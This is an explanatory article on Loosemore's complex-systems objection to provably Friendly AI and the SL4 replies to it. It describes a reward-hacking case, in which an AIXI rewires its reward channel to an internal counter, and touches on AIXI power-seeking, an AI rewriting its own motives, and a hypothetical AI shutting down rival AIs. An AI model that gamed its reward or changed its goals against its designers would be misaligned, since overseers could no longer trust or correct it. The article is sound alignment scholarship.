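# Loosemore's complex systems objection to provably Friendly AI

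## What was to be proved, and what a complex system is

In 2005 Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a mathematical proof that an artificial intelligence would keep benefiting people no matter how often it rewrote its own code. The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore answered that any generally intelligent machine that worked would probably be a complex system, meaning that nobody could derive its overall behaviour from the rules its parts follow. He argued that this made guarantees unattainable.

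Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was a research fellow there. Loosemore was an outside critic who later worked at Wells College in New York State, the address given in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper on AI motivation. The two argued on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started about superintelligent AI and the far future. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how startling a future technology is. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000, a few months before the institute was founded. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), Yudkowsky described SL4 as a "topic focus" list that preferred advanced topics to rehashed basics, so newcomers had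 to supply much of the background themselves.

### Yudkowsky's technical definition of Friendliness

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Friendliness in this sense describes outward behaviour, so an AI could have it without anything inside resembling human friendship. Yudkowsky expected such systems to improve themselves far past the human level, perhaps very quickly, and so ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Yudkowsky defined only loosely which behaviour counts as Friendly, offering "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity" as part of a quick summary and adding that the words would make sense to other humans but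 not to an early AI.

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to SL4 of 21 January, Yudkowsky (2005) tried to replace the loose description with something a machine could check. "Technical" has a special meaning here, which comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. A forecaster has a fixed amount of probability to spread over the possible outcomes, so giving more to one means giving less to another. A vague theory spreads the probability so widely that it can accommodate whatever happens, while a technical one puts nearly all of it on a small range of outcomes and is badly wrong if the outcome falls elsewhere.

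Assurance of Friendliness would then be a technical model of the AI that assigns essentially all its probability to Friendly outcomes. The model would also have to be calibrated, meaning that events it assigns a 99% probability happen about 99% of the time. The assurance would be conditional on the starting data, the starting code, and chips that behave as their designer specified. But Yudkowsky also wanted the calculation to include some probability of hardware error, and wanted a design that a single flipped bit could not destroy. The standard of rigour was Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, which calculates a failure probability of 10<sup>-64</sup> for a molecular-scale logic unit.

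From this Yudkowsky drew the definition that Loosemore's objection bears on. Friendliness, technically defined, would be "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An optimizer is a system that steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others; a recursively self-improving one also rewrites itself to do so better, and the improved version rewrites itself again. An invariant is a property that stays true through every step of a process. A chess bishop that starts on a white square is on a white square at the end of the game, and anyone can prove this without knowing a single move that the players will make, because each legal bishop move preserves the colour. For a self-rewriting AI the proof would presumably have the same shape. Show that the first version has the property, show that any version with the property only ever writes successors that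 have it too, and the property holds for all of them. Yudkowsky's plan was to encode the technical model explicitly and have the AI verify its own code against it. (Yudkowsky later described the proof in narrower terms.)

Nobody had such a proof in 2005, or a design to apply one to. Yudkowsky divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants for which it is possible to prove that a self-improving optimizer stays within them.
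2. Given an invariant from that class, design an optimizer that proves of itself that it follows the invariant. The proof may rest on an assumption, for example that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent.
3. Find a formal, checkable procedure for turning a human intention into an invariant. Yudkowsky's sample intention was "implement the collective volition of humankind".
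4. Intend something good.

The problems are connected. If the only invariants anyone can prove things about are too crude to express what people want, then solving the proof problem does not produce a Friendly AI.

The translation problem is on the list because a theorem can be true but useless. Yudkowsky's example was a buildable, self-improving version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that chooses actions to maximise a reward signal. Suppose the programmers prove that this machine will always keep the invariant "maximize reward channel". They intend the channel to be a big green button, attached to the AI, that a person presses when pleased. The AI might alter the channel so that it refers to an internal counter, which is easy to increment. The counter still satisfies the formal definition of "reward channel", so the machine keeps the invariant even though the button no longer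 affects its reward.

Defining the channel correctly would not make the project succeed either. Yudkowsky wrote that an AIXI that worked exactly as specified would rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward high, giving no weight to anything else, including human lives. AIXI researchers still take this worry seriously. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends the model to goals other than reward, grants that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

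So Yudkowsky wanted to check that the invariant matched what the programmers intended, as well as that the code satisfied the invariant. The AI would examine the whole causal history of its own creation, including its fallible programmers, and report anything a human would call a mistake. He did not require near-certainty for this check. Transistors could be modelled almost perfectly, but for the match between intention and design he mentioned a probability of, say, 90%. He described how to do any of this as "something I'm still trying to figure out".

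### The Bayesian approach

In September 2005, Loosemore attacked this programme, mostly for the theory of intelligence behind it, which Loosemore called the Bayesian approach. That theory has two working parts and one idealisation.

Probability theory governs belief. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose a lamp is one of two models, equally likely at the start. Model A flashes red half the time and model B a tenth of the time. The lamp flashes red. The probability that it is model A rises from 50% to 0.25/0.30, or about 83%.

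The agent chooses actions by their expected utility. It scores each possible outcome of an action by how much it wants that outcome, weights the scores by probability, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total. A ticket that pays a dollar if the same lamp flashes red again is worth about 43 cents, so an agent that cares only about money should buy it at 40 cents and refuse it at 45.

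AIXI is what results from pushing both parts to their limit. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described an agent that acts on its environment in cycles, and in each cycle receives an observation and a reward. The agent does not know what environment it is in. It therefore considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives shorter programs more weight, an idea Hutter took from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. In simplified form, AIXI follows the policy

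$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V^{pq}$$

where $p$ is a complete rule for choosing actions, $q$ runs over the candidate programs, $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $V^{pq}$ is the total reward that $p$ would collect if $q$ were the true environment. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. As observations come in, AIXI discards the programs that contradict them, and the surviving weights are its updated beliefs.

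No computer can run AIXI, since the sum is uncomputable. Hutter also built a cut-down version that considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a running time $t$, but its computation time grows as $t \cdot 2^{l}$. At a length of 1,000 bits, about the size of a short sentence, $2^{l}$ is around 10<sup>301</sup>. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence, and compares its distance from working algorithms to the distance between thermodynamics and a recipe for a modern engine. The report calls AIXI "optimal" in the sense that no agent can collect more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, though other agents may beat it in a particular environment.

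In the exchange that Loosemore (2005) reproduced in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Yudkowsky called Bayesian inference and expected utility a way to measure the power of an intelligence. He compared them to knowing how to measure aerodynamic lift, which is different from knowing how to build an airplane, and he did not propose to build AIXI. But he also claimed that if Loosemore named three subtleties of real-world intelligence, Yudkowsky could probably describe how AIXI would handle them, "given infinite computing power".

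Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, described followers of the approach as people who want a system that reasons in a Bayesian way overall, and who try to get it from components that work in much the same way. The rules the components follow are the system's local mechanisms, and what the whole system does is its global behaviour. Loosemore objected to the step from local mechanisms to global behaviour.

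### What Loosemore meant by a complex system

Yudkowsky had asked for one example of a useful technical understanding from chaos theory. Loosemore replied that chaos theory was a different subject, with no relevance to AI, and explained his actual objection.

Loosemore considers a system with a large number of more or less identical elements, each fairly simple but able to do some moderately interesting computation. The elements exchange messages, adapt, and are influenced from outside. According to Loosemore, such a system usually evolves chaotically and produces nothing of interest. Sometimes it goes straight to a fixed state and stays there. The remaining systems, which researchers sometimes place "on the edge of chaos", are the complex systems, and they show very ordered behaviour. Loosemore later called the three possibilities "chaotic", "dead" and "complex".

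Loosemore capitalized "Complex" to distinguish it from "complicated". An airliner is very complicated, with millions of parts, but engineers can work out from those parts how it will fly. A complex system in Loosemore's sense has global regularities that do not appear to be derivable from its local rules by any form of analytic mathematics. Researchers in the field call such regularities emergent. Some of these regularities recur in systems whose local rules have little in common.

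Loosemore later called the missing derivation a global-local disconnect in *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*. The paper appeared in 2007 in the proceedings of a 2006 workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than specialised abilities.

Loosemore meant "not derivable" in a strong sense, and sided with those who think that many such problems are impossible to solve rather than merely hard. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also wrote on SL4, used a weaker notion. He defined an unpredictable emergent phenomenon as behaviour of a whole that one could in principle predict from the parts, though the calculation would be extremely difficult in practice. *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (Wilson, 2005) quoted this definition two weeks after Loosemore's message. The two definitions cover many of the same systems, but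 only Loosemore's requires that no derivation exist.

Chaos theory and complex systems both involve unpredictability, but for different reasons. Chaotic systems, such as the weather, are hard to forecast because measurements are imperfect and a tiny difference in the starting state can grow until it leads to a quite different future. In a complex system, the difficulty remains even if the starting state is known exactly. An observer can plainly see a regularity in the system's behavior, record it and rely on it next time, but has no way to derive it from the system's rules.

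### The Game of Life

Loosemore's standard illustration was the Game of Life, an invention of the British mathematician John Conway that first became public in October 1970, in the magazine *Scientific American*. It has no players. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all the cells change together by these rules:

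- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Some consequences of the rules are easy to work out by hand. If the only live cells are three in a horizontal row, each end cell has one live neighbour and dies, the middle cell has two and survives, and the dead cells directly above and below the middle each have three and come alive. The row becomes a column, then a row again at the next step, and keeps alternating for ever.

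The glider is a pattern of five live cells. Here it is over four steps, with `#` for a live cell:

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

After four steps the glider has its original shape again, one square further down and one to the right. If nothing gets in its way, it keeps moving diagonally across the grid forever. But the cells themselves never move, and the rules contain no term for motion or objects. Richard Guy found the glider in 1969, before the game was public, while Conway's group was tracking another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino. The R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle down and produces six gliders along the way.

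Although Conway chose the rules, he wrongly conjectured that no finite pattern could grow for ever. He offered fifty dollars for a proof or a disproof by the end of 1970. In November a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Bill Gosper disproved the conjecture and won the money with the glider gun, a pattern that sends out a new glider every thirty steps.

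## Loosemore's argument, step by step

Conway wrote the rules of the Game of Life and guessed wrong about what they could produce. Loosemore thought AI designers were in the same position, with far more complicated rules. In the message of 7 September 2005, he imagined a function that would take the game's rules as input and return descriptions of every regular form that appears on the grid, including glider guns. He was sure that nobody would ever find such a function, because none exists.

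Loosemore did not number the steps of his argument. Put in order, with some gaps filled from a message he sent the next day, they are roughly these:

1. In a complex system, nobody can derive the global behaviour from the local mechanisms.
2. A general intelligence has to learn, form its own concepts and connect them to the world. The mechanisms that do this usually make a system complex.
3. So a general intelligence that works will probably be a complex system.
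4. In complex systems, the global behaviour rarely resembles the local mechanisms. Followers of the Bayesian approach nevertheless take the kind of reasoning they want from the whole system and assume that the parts should work that way too.
5. So their designs may never produce the intelligence they expect.
6. If working general intelligences are complex, nobody can absolutely guarantee that one will be Friendly.

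Loosemore called the claim about guarantees a "vital corollary" and gave it one short paragraph. The claim depends on a premise he left unstated, that a guarantee would have to derive the AI's overall behaviour from its design. It does not depend on his complaint about Bayesian parts, because someone who built a working intelligence another way would still have built a complex system and would still have no guarantee. Loosemore's wording is inconsistent on this point. He first told Yudkowsky that a guarantee was impossible "the way you are trying to do it", then said in the next sentence that guarantees are impossible if working systems are complex, whoever builds them.

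The argument also relies on two different facts about complex systems. Nobody can derive the whole from the parts, and the whole does not look like the parts. The second can be true without the first. For example, the pressure of a gas is nothing like the motion of a molecule, yet physicists calculate the pressure from the motion. The prediction that Bayesian designs will fail depends mostly on the lack of resemblance, while the corollary about Friendliness depends on the lack of a derivation.

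### Where the complexity comes in

In *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) used an imaginary complex systems researcher to answer a reply Yudkowsky could have made: that Bayes's theorem is perfectly well understood, and a machine built on it need not be complex. The researcher grants that the Bayesian core may be as predictable as any conventional program. But a whole mind also needs an apparatus that links its internal representations to things in the world, and it has to build those links itself, through its own learning and senses. The researcher expects this apparatus to be the source of complexity because it contains the most adaptive components. According to the researcher, whenever people have put such components into a system, it has become chaotic, dead or complex.

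AI researchers call this the grounding problem. A programmer can give a machine the symbol "cup" and a list of facts about cups, and the machine can then reason about cups without having to recognise one. In Loosemore's view, the programmer has done the hard part for it. If a machine has to form the concept of a cup from camera images, and revise it as it processes more images, it needs parts that keep adjusting to the world and to one another.

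Loosemore thought a design without such parts could work at first, if the programmers supplied a few well-structured pieces of knowledge, and then gradually fail. He compared this to laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface. The tiles fit on a small patch because it looks flat, but the pattern cannot cover the whole surface.

In 2008 a blogger suggested one way to show that an unbuilt mind would be complex. The blogger argued that a planning program has to search through a great many possible plans, often with no shortcut to the result, so intelligence involves complexity. Loosemore agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument, because an opponent could reply that planning programs keep getting better and that the supposed barrier was just pessimism about the rate of progress.

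Loosemore's own evidence concerned low-level mechanisms. He wrote that a census of all the systems people have described as complex would show that these mechanisms have something in common, which he summed up as "tangled and nonlinear". The units depend on one another in ways that nobody can write as clean, solvable equations. He argued that proposals for intelligent machines have the same features, and that designers who deny this have usually left out how their systems would develop. He conceded that the common features are very hard to define, and that no fixed set of them always produces complexity.

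The second step is therefore a fairly loose induction from other systems. Loosemore wrote of a "massive body of evidence", but neither of the September messages cites a study of how often adaptive systems turn out complex. The step will seem natural to readers who share his impression of the field, but other readers have little to check.

### The comparison with epicycles

Yudkowsky offered to show how AIXI would handle any three subtleties of intelligence. Loosemore replied that a follower of Ptolemy could have made the same offer, with an infinite number of epicycles in place of infinite computing power. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the Earth stood at the centre, and each planet moved on a small circle, an epicycle, whose own centre travelled around a larger circle. By adding more circles, an astronomer can match almost any observed path as closely as they like. The follower of Ptolemy could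 therefore have made good on the offer, even though planets do not move on epicycles.

Loosemore objected that Yudkowsky had mistaken a formalism that describes intelligence for the mechanism that produces it. He said he did not mean that there are situations a Bayesian reasoner cannot handle, and that naming three subtleties would be like Copernicus quarrelling with an opponent over the exact orbit of Mercury.

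Loosemore also quoted an astronomy textbook on Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre but still assumed circular motion and so needed epicycles of his own. Copernicus used at least as many circles as the older model, and could explain no observation that Ptolemy's followers could not. He defended his theory as simple and elegant. Loosemore made a similar appeal to simplicity. He argued that a finished Bayesian AGI would be a complex system, but unlike every other complex system that researchers had studied, it would show the same behaviour in the whole as in the parts. He called such an AGI "an utter freak of a complex system", and thought Occam's razor was reason enough not to expect one.

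Yudkowsky disputed what the history of astronomy shows, but the comparison weakens Loosemore's argument even as Loosemore presents it. The textbook describes a period when the evidence favoured neither theory. If AI was in such a period in 2005, the choice between Loosemore's paradigm and Yudkowsky's rested on judgements of plausibility, and a "vital corollary" of one paradigm could be no more certain than those judgements.

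### Theoretical psychology

Loosemore made the wider argument about research method in his workshop paper, published in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), edited by Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang. In the abstract he is more cautious than on SL4, calling it "virtually impossible" to derive global behaviour from local rules and "arguable" that intelligent systems must involve some complexity. The abstract is about how to do AI research and does not address Friendliness, so the claim about guarantees rests on the SL4 messages. Years later, Loosemore was still citing the paper, along with *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (2011), as a published statement of his case.

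In the paper, Loosemore was concerned with the reverse of prediction. A designer starts with the desired behaviour and has to find mechanisms that will produce it. Loosemore later said the paper's central question was whether Conway could have written down the patterns he wanted to see and then worked out which rules would generate them.

Newton did something like this for the planets. The orbits were known to be ellipses, and Newton guessed that gravity follows an inverse square law, then proved that such a law produces elliptical orbits. Loosemore argued that Newton could make this guess only because a compact relationship connects the law and the orbits. If the orbits instead had some bizarre shape that came from interactions among five million species of subatomic particle, and the shape could be derived only by simulating them all, Newton would never have arrived at a hypothesis to test.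 One of Loosemore's critics insisted that running many simulations and searching the results for patterns was a way of predicting those patterns. Loosemore answered that such prediction doesn't help a designer, who needs to get from the patterns back to the rules.

He instead proposed "theoretical psychology", in which researchers would systematically vary the supposed local mechanisms of intelligence and measure how the whole system's performance changes. He claimed that the few similar attempts had quickly produced impressive results.

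Loosemore gave his most detailed picture of the danger in a message to a mailing list about AGI. He imagined that evolution had built minds from "concept-builder" units that compete with each other in peculiar ways. Most are inactive at any moment, some create new units, and some come to respond mainly to what a few of their neighbours are doing. Someone who looked inside would still see a lot of order. One unit would seem to stand for "chair" and another for "upside-down", and the creation of a new unit would look like two concepts combining into a third. The natural next step would be to build a tidy version, in which every unit has a precise meaning and new ones arise by clear rules.

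In Loosemore's story, the tidy version does not work because the original depended on its disorder. The system could be 99% understandable, with only 1% that appears to serve no purpose, and the tidy version would still fail without that 1%. The designer cannot work out what is missing, because what the missing mechanisms look like has no relationship to what they do for the system. Loosemore compared the search for them to reading through a catalogue of all possible mechanisms from the first page. The catalogue might also contain nothing that would rescue that particular design.

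This leaves researchers three ways to proceed. They can build the tidy version and hope it works, which Loosemore thought many of them were doing. They can build it and then look for the missing ingredient, the approach he attributed to Goertzel. Or they can do what Loosemore favoured, which was to stay as close as possible to the human cognitive system, which evolution has already produced through its own search, and adjust parameters to make up the remaining difference.

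Loosemore said himself that the example is made up. It shows how little complexity it would take to defeat a designer, but it isn't evidence that real minds contain any. If they do, Yudkowsky's project would need a proof about the AI's behaviour that covers the last 1% as well.

### The limits Loosemore set

Loosemore hedged the argument more than its tone suggests. When he reposted it to SL4 in August 2006, he added a postscript saying that a full Bayesian AGI would not necessarily be complex. There were only "overwhelming indications" that it would be, and he said it would be "extraordinarily interesting" if they proved misleading. He was more explicit when he gave the concept-builder example, saying that the argument was about risks. He asked how likely it is that intelligent systems are complex, and what happens if they are and researchers have ignored the possibility. He thought the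 risk was high enough that researchers should assume the worst.

He also said that nobody would ever be able to measure this risk. Researchers who ignored the problem would not see clear evidence of it. They would start new approaches, abandon them when they stalled, and conclude that AI was harder than they had thought. Loosemore considered this a fair description of the previous fifty years. But the field would have looked much the same to researchers if AI were simply harder than they had thought, so the record up to 2008 favours his explanation only weakly.

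Loosemore believed that other approaches would achieve AGI, but he refused to discuss them on SL4 until people had understood the criticism. He rejected only absolute guarantees of Friendliness. In September 2005 he wrote that other indications of it were "a different matter".

### Experiments on motivation

In October 2005, Loosemore described what those indications might be. Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, quoted long passages of the plan to attack them. Loosemore had written, "Proofs are for mathematicians", and likened proving something about an AGI's behaviour to proving that no tree could ever evolve to have a red smiley face on every leaf.

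Loosemore's plan began with a software environment in which researchers could quickly build many different systems and study the effects of changing their local mechanisms. Each system would have a motivational and emotional component, separate from its stack of immediate goals. Researchers would put different motivational components into small cognitive systems and let these interact in simple virtual worlds. They would observe how stable the systems were, how they cooperated and how they responded to threats. They would also look for signs of breakdown, and perhaps follow a system's "thoughts" to see how its view of the world interacted with its motives. Loosemore suspected they would find that motivation and intellect were separable, as he thought they were in humans. He described humans as intellects with aggressive motivational systems "tacked on underneath".

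Loosemore had already relied on this separation in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, a message of 17 August (Loosemore, 2005), where he argued that an AI that understood its own motives could override them. Another list member, Brian Atkins, had objected that understanding a desire does not create a wish to change it. Atkins asked where in its software an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would decide to override that goal, and answered, "It simply won't, because that isn't what it wants."

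Loosemore answered from his own experience. Under stress he sometimes shouted at his son and regretted it afterwards. Given the choice, he would permanently switch off the "anger module". He wrote that this wish came from "pure self-knowledge", not from a newly acquired motivation. An AI could act on such a wish by switching off the module itself. He concluded that its final motives would therefore depend on a feedback loop between understanding and self-alteration, and were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with".

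The example does not really answer Atkins. A father who regrets shouting at his son presumably already cares about him. Self-knowledge let Loosemore identify the module that was getting in the way, but his wish to be rid of it could easily have come from that affection, as Atkins would expect.

Loosemore also considered an AI that starts with nothing but curiosity. It realises that it could make itself enjoy anything, and asks what it would like to enjoy. Some choices, such as a passion for paperclips or complete amorality, could eventually lead it to wipe out all sentient life. Compassion for sentient beings removes that risk and limits its later choices. Loosemore believed the AI would lean towards compassion because it would understand that its thinking and feeling were the products of earlier sentient beings. It would then shut down any rival AIs until it could redesign their motives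 too. He called the lean towards compassion a slight inclination in a mind with "no criteria either way", not a law of nature. But a mind with no criteria has no reason to lean either way, and Loosemore does not seem to explain why it would prefer to protect sentient life.

If Loosemore was right that an AI's initial motives don't settle its final ones, that is a second reason to doubt Yudkowsky's programme, and it doesn't depend on complexity. Nobody can prove that an AI will keep its starting motives if it can reason its way out of any of them.

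By 2011 he was arguing for something close to the opposite. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, a message to the extropy-chat mailing list, Loosemore (2011) described thinking as the work of a swarm of simple agents, each adjusting itself to fit its neighbours. In his account, the motivational system is a diffuse set of agents that pushes the swarm towards wanting certain things. A very large number of constraints reinforce one another, so a bizarre new motive would have to break many of them at once, and the system always settles back. He argued that a human-like system built without selfishness and aggression would be an "altruistic saint". Its empathy for humans would not drift, and if it could redesign itself, it would keep its motives consistent with the original ones. A cosmic ray that struck the motivation module would be about as likely to make the system violent as to give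 a person a working third arm.

In 2012 Loosemore put this more carefully, writing that another motivational mechanism "might" lead to extremely stable systems, and he drew attention to the word "might". In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he predicted that an AGI whose design led it to harm people in the name of friendliness would notice the incoherence and modify itself to be less unstable, and probably safer.

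These hopes are partly compatible with the denial of guarantees. People can rely on a glider in the Game of Life to move diagonally across an empty grid without deriving its behavior from the rules. Similarly, researchers might test a motivational system thousands of times, find that it always returns to empathy, and have good grounds for confidence without a proof. The cautious 2012 statement fits this reasoning well.

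Loosemore's 2011 message fits this badly. He reports no experiments in it. He starts from the way the agents constrain one another and concludes that the whole system "cannot" develop bizarre motives, even after redesigning itself. He had told Yudkowsky that nobody could make this kind of inference, from local mechanisms to global behaviour, about a working mind. The message is also hard to reconcile with his view in August 2005, when he expected that even an AI with violent initial motives would freely choose whether to keep them. In 2011 the starting motives determine everything, because the AI preserves what it already wants. Atkins had said much the same about the paperclip maker.

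## How Yudkowsky and other critics replied

Yudkowsky accepted part of the criticism. In the exchange that Loosemore reproduced on 7 September 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that he understood the difference between "a design goal and a design". He used Bayesian theory as his standard, and he thought that anyone who tried to build a mind without a standard was likely to fail.

### Ellipses and epicycles

Yudkowsky's second reply, which Loosemore quoted in part the next day, reversed the comparison with Ptolemy. Loosemore had likened Bayesian theory to the epicycles, and Yudkowsky likened it to the ellipses. In his version, planets really move in ellipses, but ellipses take too long to compute, so astronomers have to approximate them with epicycles. The astronomers still need to know that the true paths are ellipses, because that knowledge helps them write fast epicycle programs and find good approximations.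 Someone who forgot this might stare at the screen for months and start to believe that planets really move in epicycles. Likewise, he argued, a designer who has only enough computing power to approximate Bayesian reasoning should know that Bayesian reasoning is what they are approximating.

Loosemore answered that Yudkowsky had missed the point. He repeated his own version of the analogy and did not address the reversed one, so each man kept an analogy that assumed his own view of Bayesian theory. Yudkowsky was right that a standard of correct belief can be worth knowing even if nobody can compute it, and a discovery about how brains work would not refute Bayes's theorem. But a designer cannot learn from a standard which parts to use. If a system scores well by that standard, its internal workings might still look nothing like Bayesian reasoning, which is roughly what Loosemore expected.

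They also disagreed about grounding, the link between symbols and things. Yudkowsky conceded that earlier Bayesians had skipped the problem. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, for instance, described a reasoning "robot" that came with its hypotheses already formulated. But Yudkowsky thought Bayesian theory could account for grounding, since "AIXI can learn to walk across a room", and he pointed to his paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Loosemore wanted to see a real computer do it. When Michael Wilson, an AI developer who supported SIAI's approach, cited the same paper in October, Loosemore replied that it had not solved the problem. Wilson agreed, saying it proposed a solution "in abstract", without much constructive detail.

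### The demand for a prediction

Yudkowsky wanted complexity theory to supply something that would help people guess observable outcomes better than chance. He had already seen what an answer might look like. In August, another list member, Phil Goetz, had suggested three things that a complexity theorist might say about minds:

- If you plot the number of a system's goals against their importance, the result follows a power law, with a few goals mattering enormously and a great many mattering little.
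- Above some critical number of possible actions, the system's behaviour spreads into more and more states instead of settling into fewer.
- The balance between trying new hypotheses and exploiting confirmed ones has two thresholds, which separate static, dynamic and unstable modes of operation.

Yudkowsky called these the first interesting, falsifiable claims he had ever heard about complexity and intelligence, and asked whether Goetz had made them up, which Goetz had.

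Goetz then explained where each idea came from. Power laws turn up in earthquakes, sandpile avalanches and the time that patterns in the Game of Life take to settle. Thresholds are also well known: if someone fills the squares of an endless grid at random, groups of filled squares that share sides stay finite until about 59% of the grid is full, and above that an infinite group appears. But Goetz had "no good reason" to think that the importance of goals follows a power law, and he thought the number of inferences a system makes while planning for a goal was a better candidate. He withdrew the second claim as he had worded it, because nobody has a clear definition of the states a real organism can be in. The third came from work on genetic algorithms, which are programs that evolve solutions by mutation and selection. Too little mutation makes their search slow, and too much gives poor results.

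The best examples in the debate came from someone who improvised them and did not vouch for them. In his second reply, Yudkowsky asked for a predictive equation about cognitive systems. Loosemore refused to look for one. He said he was attacking the whole paradigm, not claiming that somebody at Santa Fe, the New Mexico centre of complexity research, had an equation that beat the Bayesian formalism. This is partly fair, since a person who argues that no equation connects the parts of a mind to its behaviour can hardly be expected to produce one. But Loosemore also claimed to know what usually happens when people build adaptive systems, which should allow some predictions, for instance about how often such systems become complex and which features make the difference. He offered a general expectation that Bayesian designs would stall.

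Wilson thought the field had produced "a vast amount of hype", some interesting mathematics and very few useful predictions in other subjects. He admitted that he had formed this opinion from the science press and said that evidence would easily change it.

Yudkowsky said he was open to changing his mind too. He could imagine studying the field and then telling himself, "I can't believe I tried to do this without studying complexity theory." But he found it hard to decide how to use his limited study time. He was also urging Loosemore to learn the mathematics of evolution, because natural selection and human intelligence are powerful optimisation processes that work very differently. Loosemore had compared this to making a student of computer structure learn every detail of the gliders in the Game of Life, and neither man seems to have persuaded the other to do the suggested reading.

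### Keeping only the goals within bounds

On 20 September, Wilson set out his position, and to a lesser extent SIAI's, in twelve points. The second, and the most important for Loosemore's corollary, was that SIAI needed the AI's optimisation targets, the outcomes it steers towards, to stay inside a certain region as the AI developed, but did not need to predict what it would do or think. Wilson agreed that predicting much more than this would be impossible. Within those limits he was happy for the system to show "all kinds of emergence and Complexity", although he expected less of it than most people did.

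This directly answers the premise that a guarantee has to derive the AI's overall behaviour from its design. A chess programmer cannot say which moves the program will make, but can be fairly sure that it will try to win. Wilson wanted that kind of assurance for a machine that rewrites itself.

He did not think every design would have it. The AI would have to be Bayesian "from the ground up" and "causally clean". He didn't fully define the second term, but the idea was to restrict how components can interact, so that joining them never breaks a constraint set from above. Rational components in a rational framework would then make a rational whole, at every scale. Wilson said one could reasonably call the structure fractal.

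Loosemore had told designers to build this "freak" before claiming that they could, and Wilson was proposing to do so. He saw no reason to object to a system that was complex in some respects and not in others, since plenty of existing technology was already like that. He was working on a demonstration but said it would take time, so he could not meet the challenge in 2005.

Wilson thought that strong verification was probably possible for an AI with unlimited computing power. Whether any practical design could satisfy the same requirements was an open question, and he knew of nobody else working on it. When he first accepted the requirements, they seemed to rule out all the powerful techniques he knew, including genetic algorithms and neural networks that change their own connections, because these don't reliably obey constraints. He compared them to "soft" real-time software, which usually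 meets its deadlines, whereas "hard" real-time software has to meet every one. After some research he came to believe that acceptable replacements existed, but he offered this only as a personal opinion.

Wilson wrote that if the proof turned out to be impossible, people should go ahead with the best probabilistic methods available, or perhaps work on increasing human intelligence first. He objected to giving up early, and suspected that many people dismissed the problem to get on with the fun of designing an AI. He agreed with Loosemore that the brain is a complex system, and that someone might build an AGI through emergence, with enough brute force, neuroscience or luck. But he thought this was "a /really bad idea/", because the result would probably be hostile to human goals.

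In his October proposal, Loosemore wrote that proofs are for mathematicians. He discussed proofs of "the behavior of an AGI" in general and did not address the narrower target. Wilson replied that AIs open to formal verification would simply resemble software more than organisms, and would probably use existing computers more efficiently. Loosemore protested that he had said no such thing, and Wilson answered that Loosemore's assertion implied it.

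### Proofs about cognition and proofs about outcomes

Yudkowsky narrowed the claim in a 2010 comment, which Goertzel quoted and discussed in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010) and the blog posts leading up to it. The proof would cover only what happens inside the "highly deterministic environment of a CPU", and so only the AI's cognition, not whether the AI has good effects on the physical universe. Yudkowsky's example of a theorem was that the AI will try to maximise a specified goal function, given its beliefs, and will preserve this whole property as it modifies itself.

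Goertzel called an AI that satisfies such a theorem "internally Friendly", and one that actually does good in the world "physically Friendly". An AI could be internally Friendly without being physically Friendly if, for example, aliens destroyed any planet that produced a being with an IQ over 1,000. Someone could rule out such cases by assumption, but would then have to state the assumptions, which would rest on current science. Goertzel thought that the best possible proof of physical Friendliness would be like a proof from the 1800s that nuclear weapons are impossible, which could have followed correctly from the physics of the time.

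He was more hopeful about the internal part, as long as the AI could not rewrite absolutely everything. He sketched a fixed "meta-architecture" that works roughly like this:

1. A Searcher looks for new programs that could run the AI.
2. A Predictor estimates which futures each program would lead to. A hard-wired Tester checks how well the Predictor would have done on stored records of the past.
3. A Goal Evaluator, separate from the rest of the system, scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal.
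4. A fixed metaprogram puts the best-scoring program in charge of the AI's actions. It also looks for better Searchers and Predictors.

The goal includes keeping this arrangement. The "Chinese parent" in the title is the Goal Evaluator. The name comes from a Chinese friend of Goertzel's, who joked that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it and nag it about its original goals.

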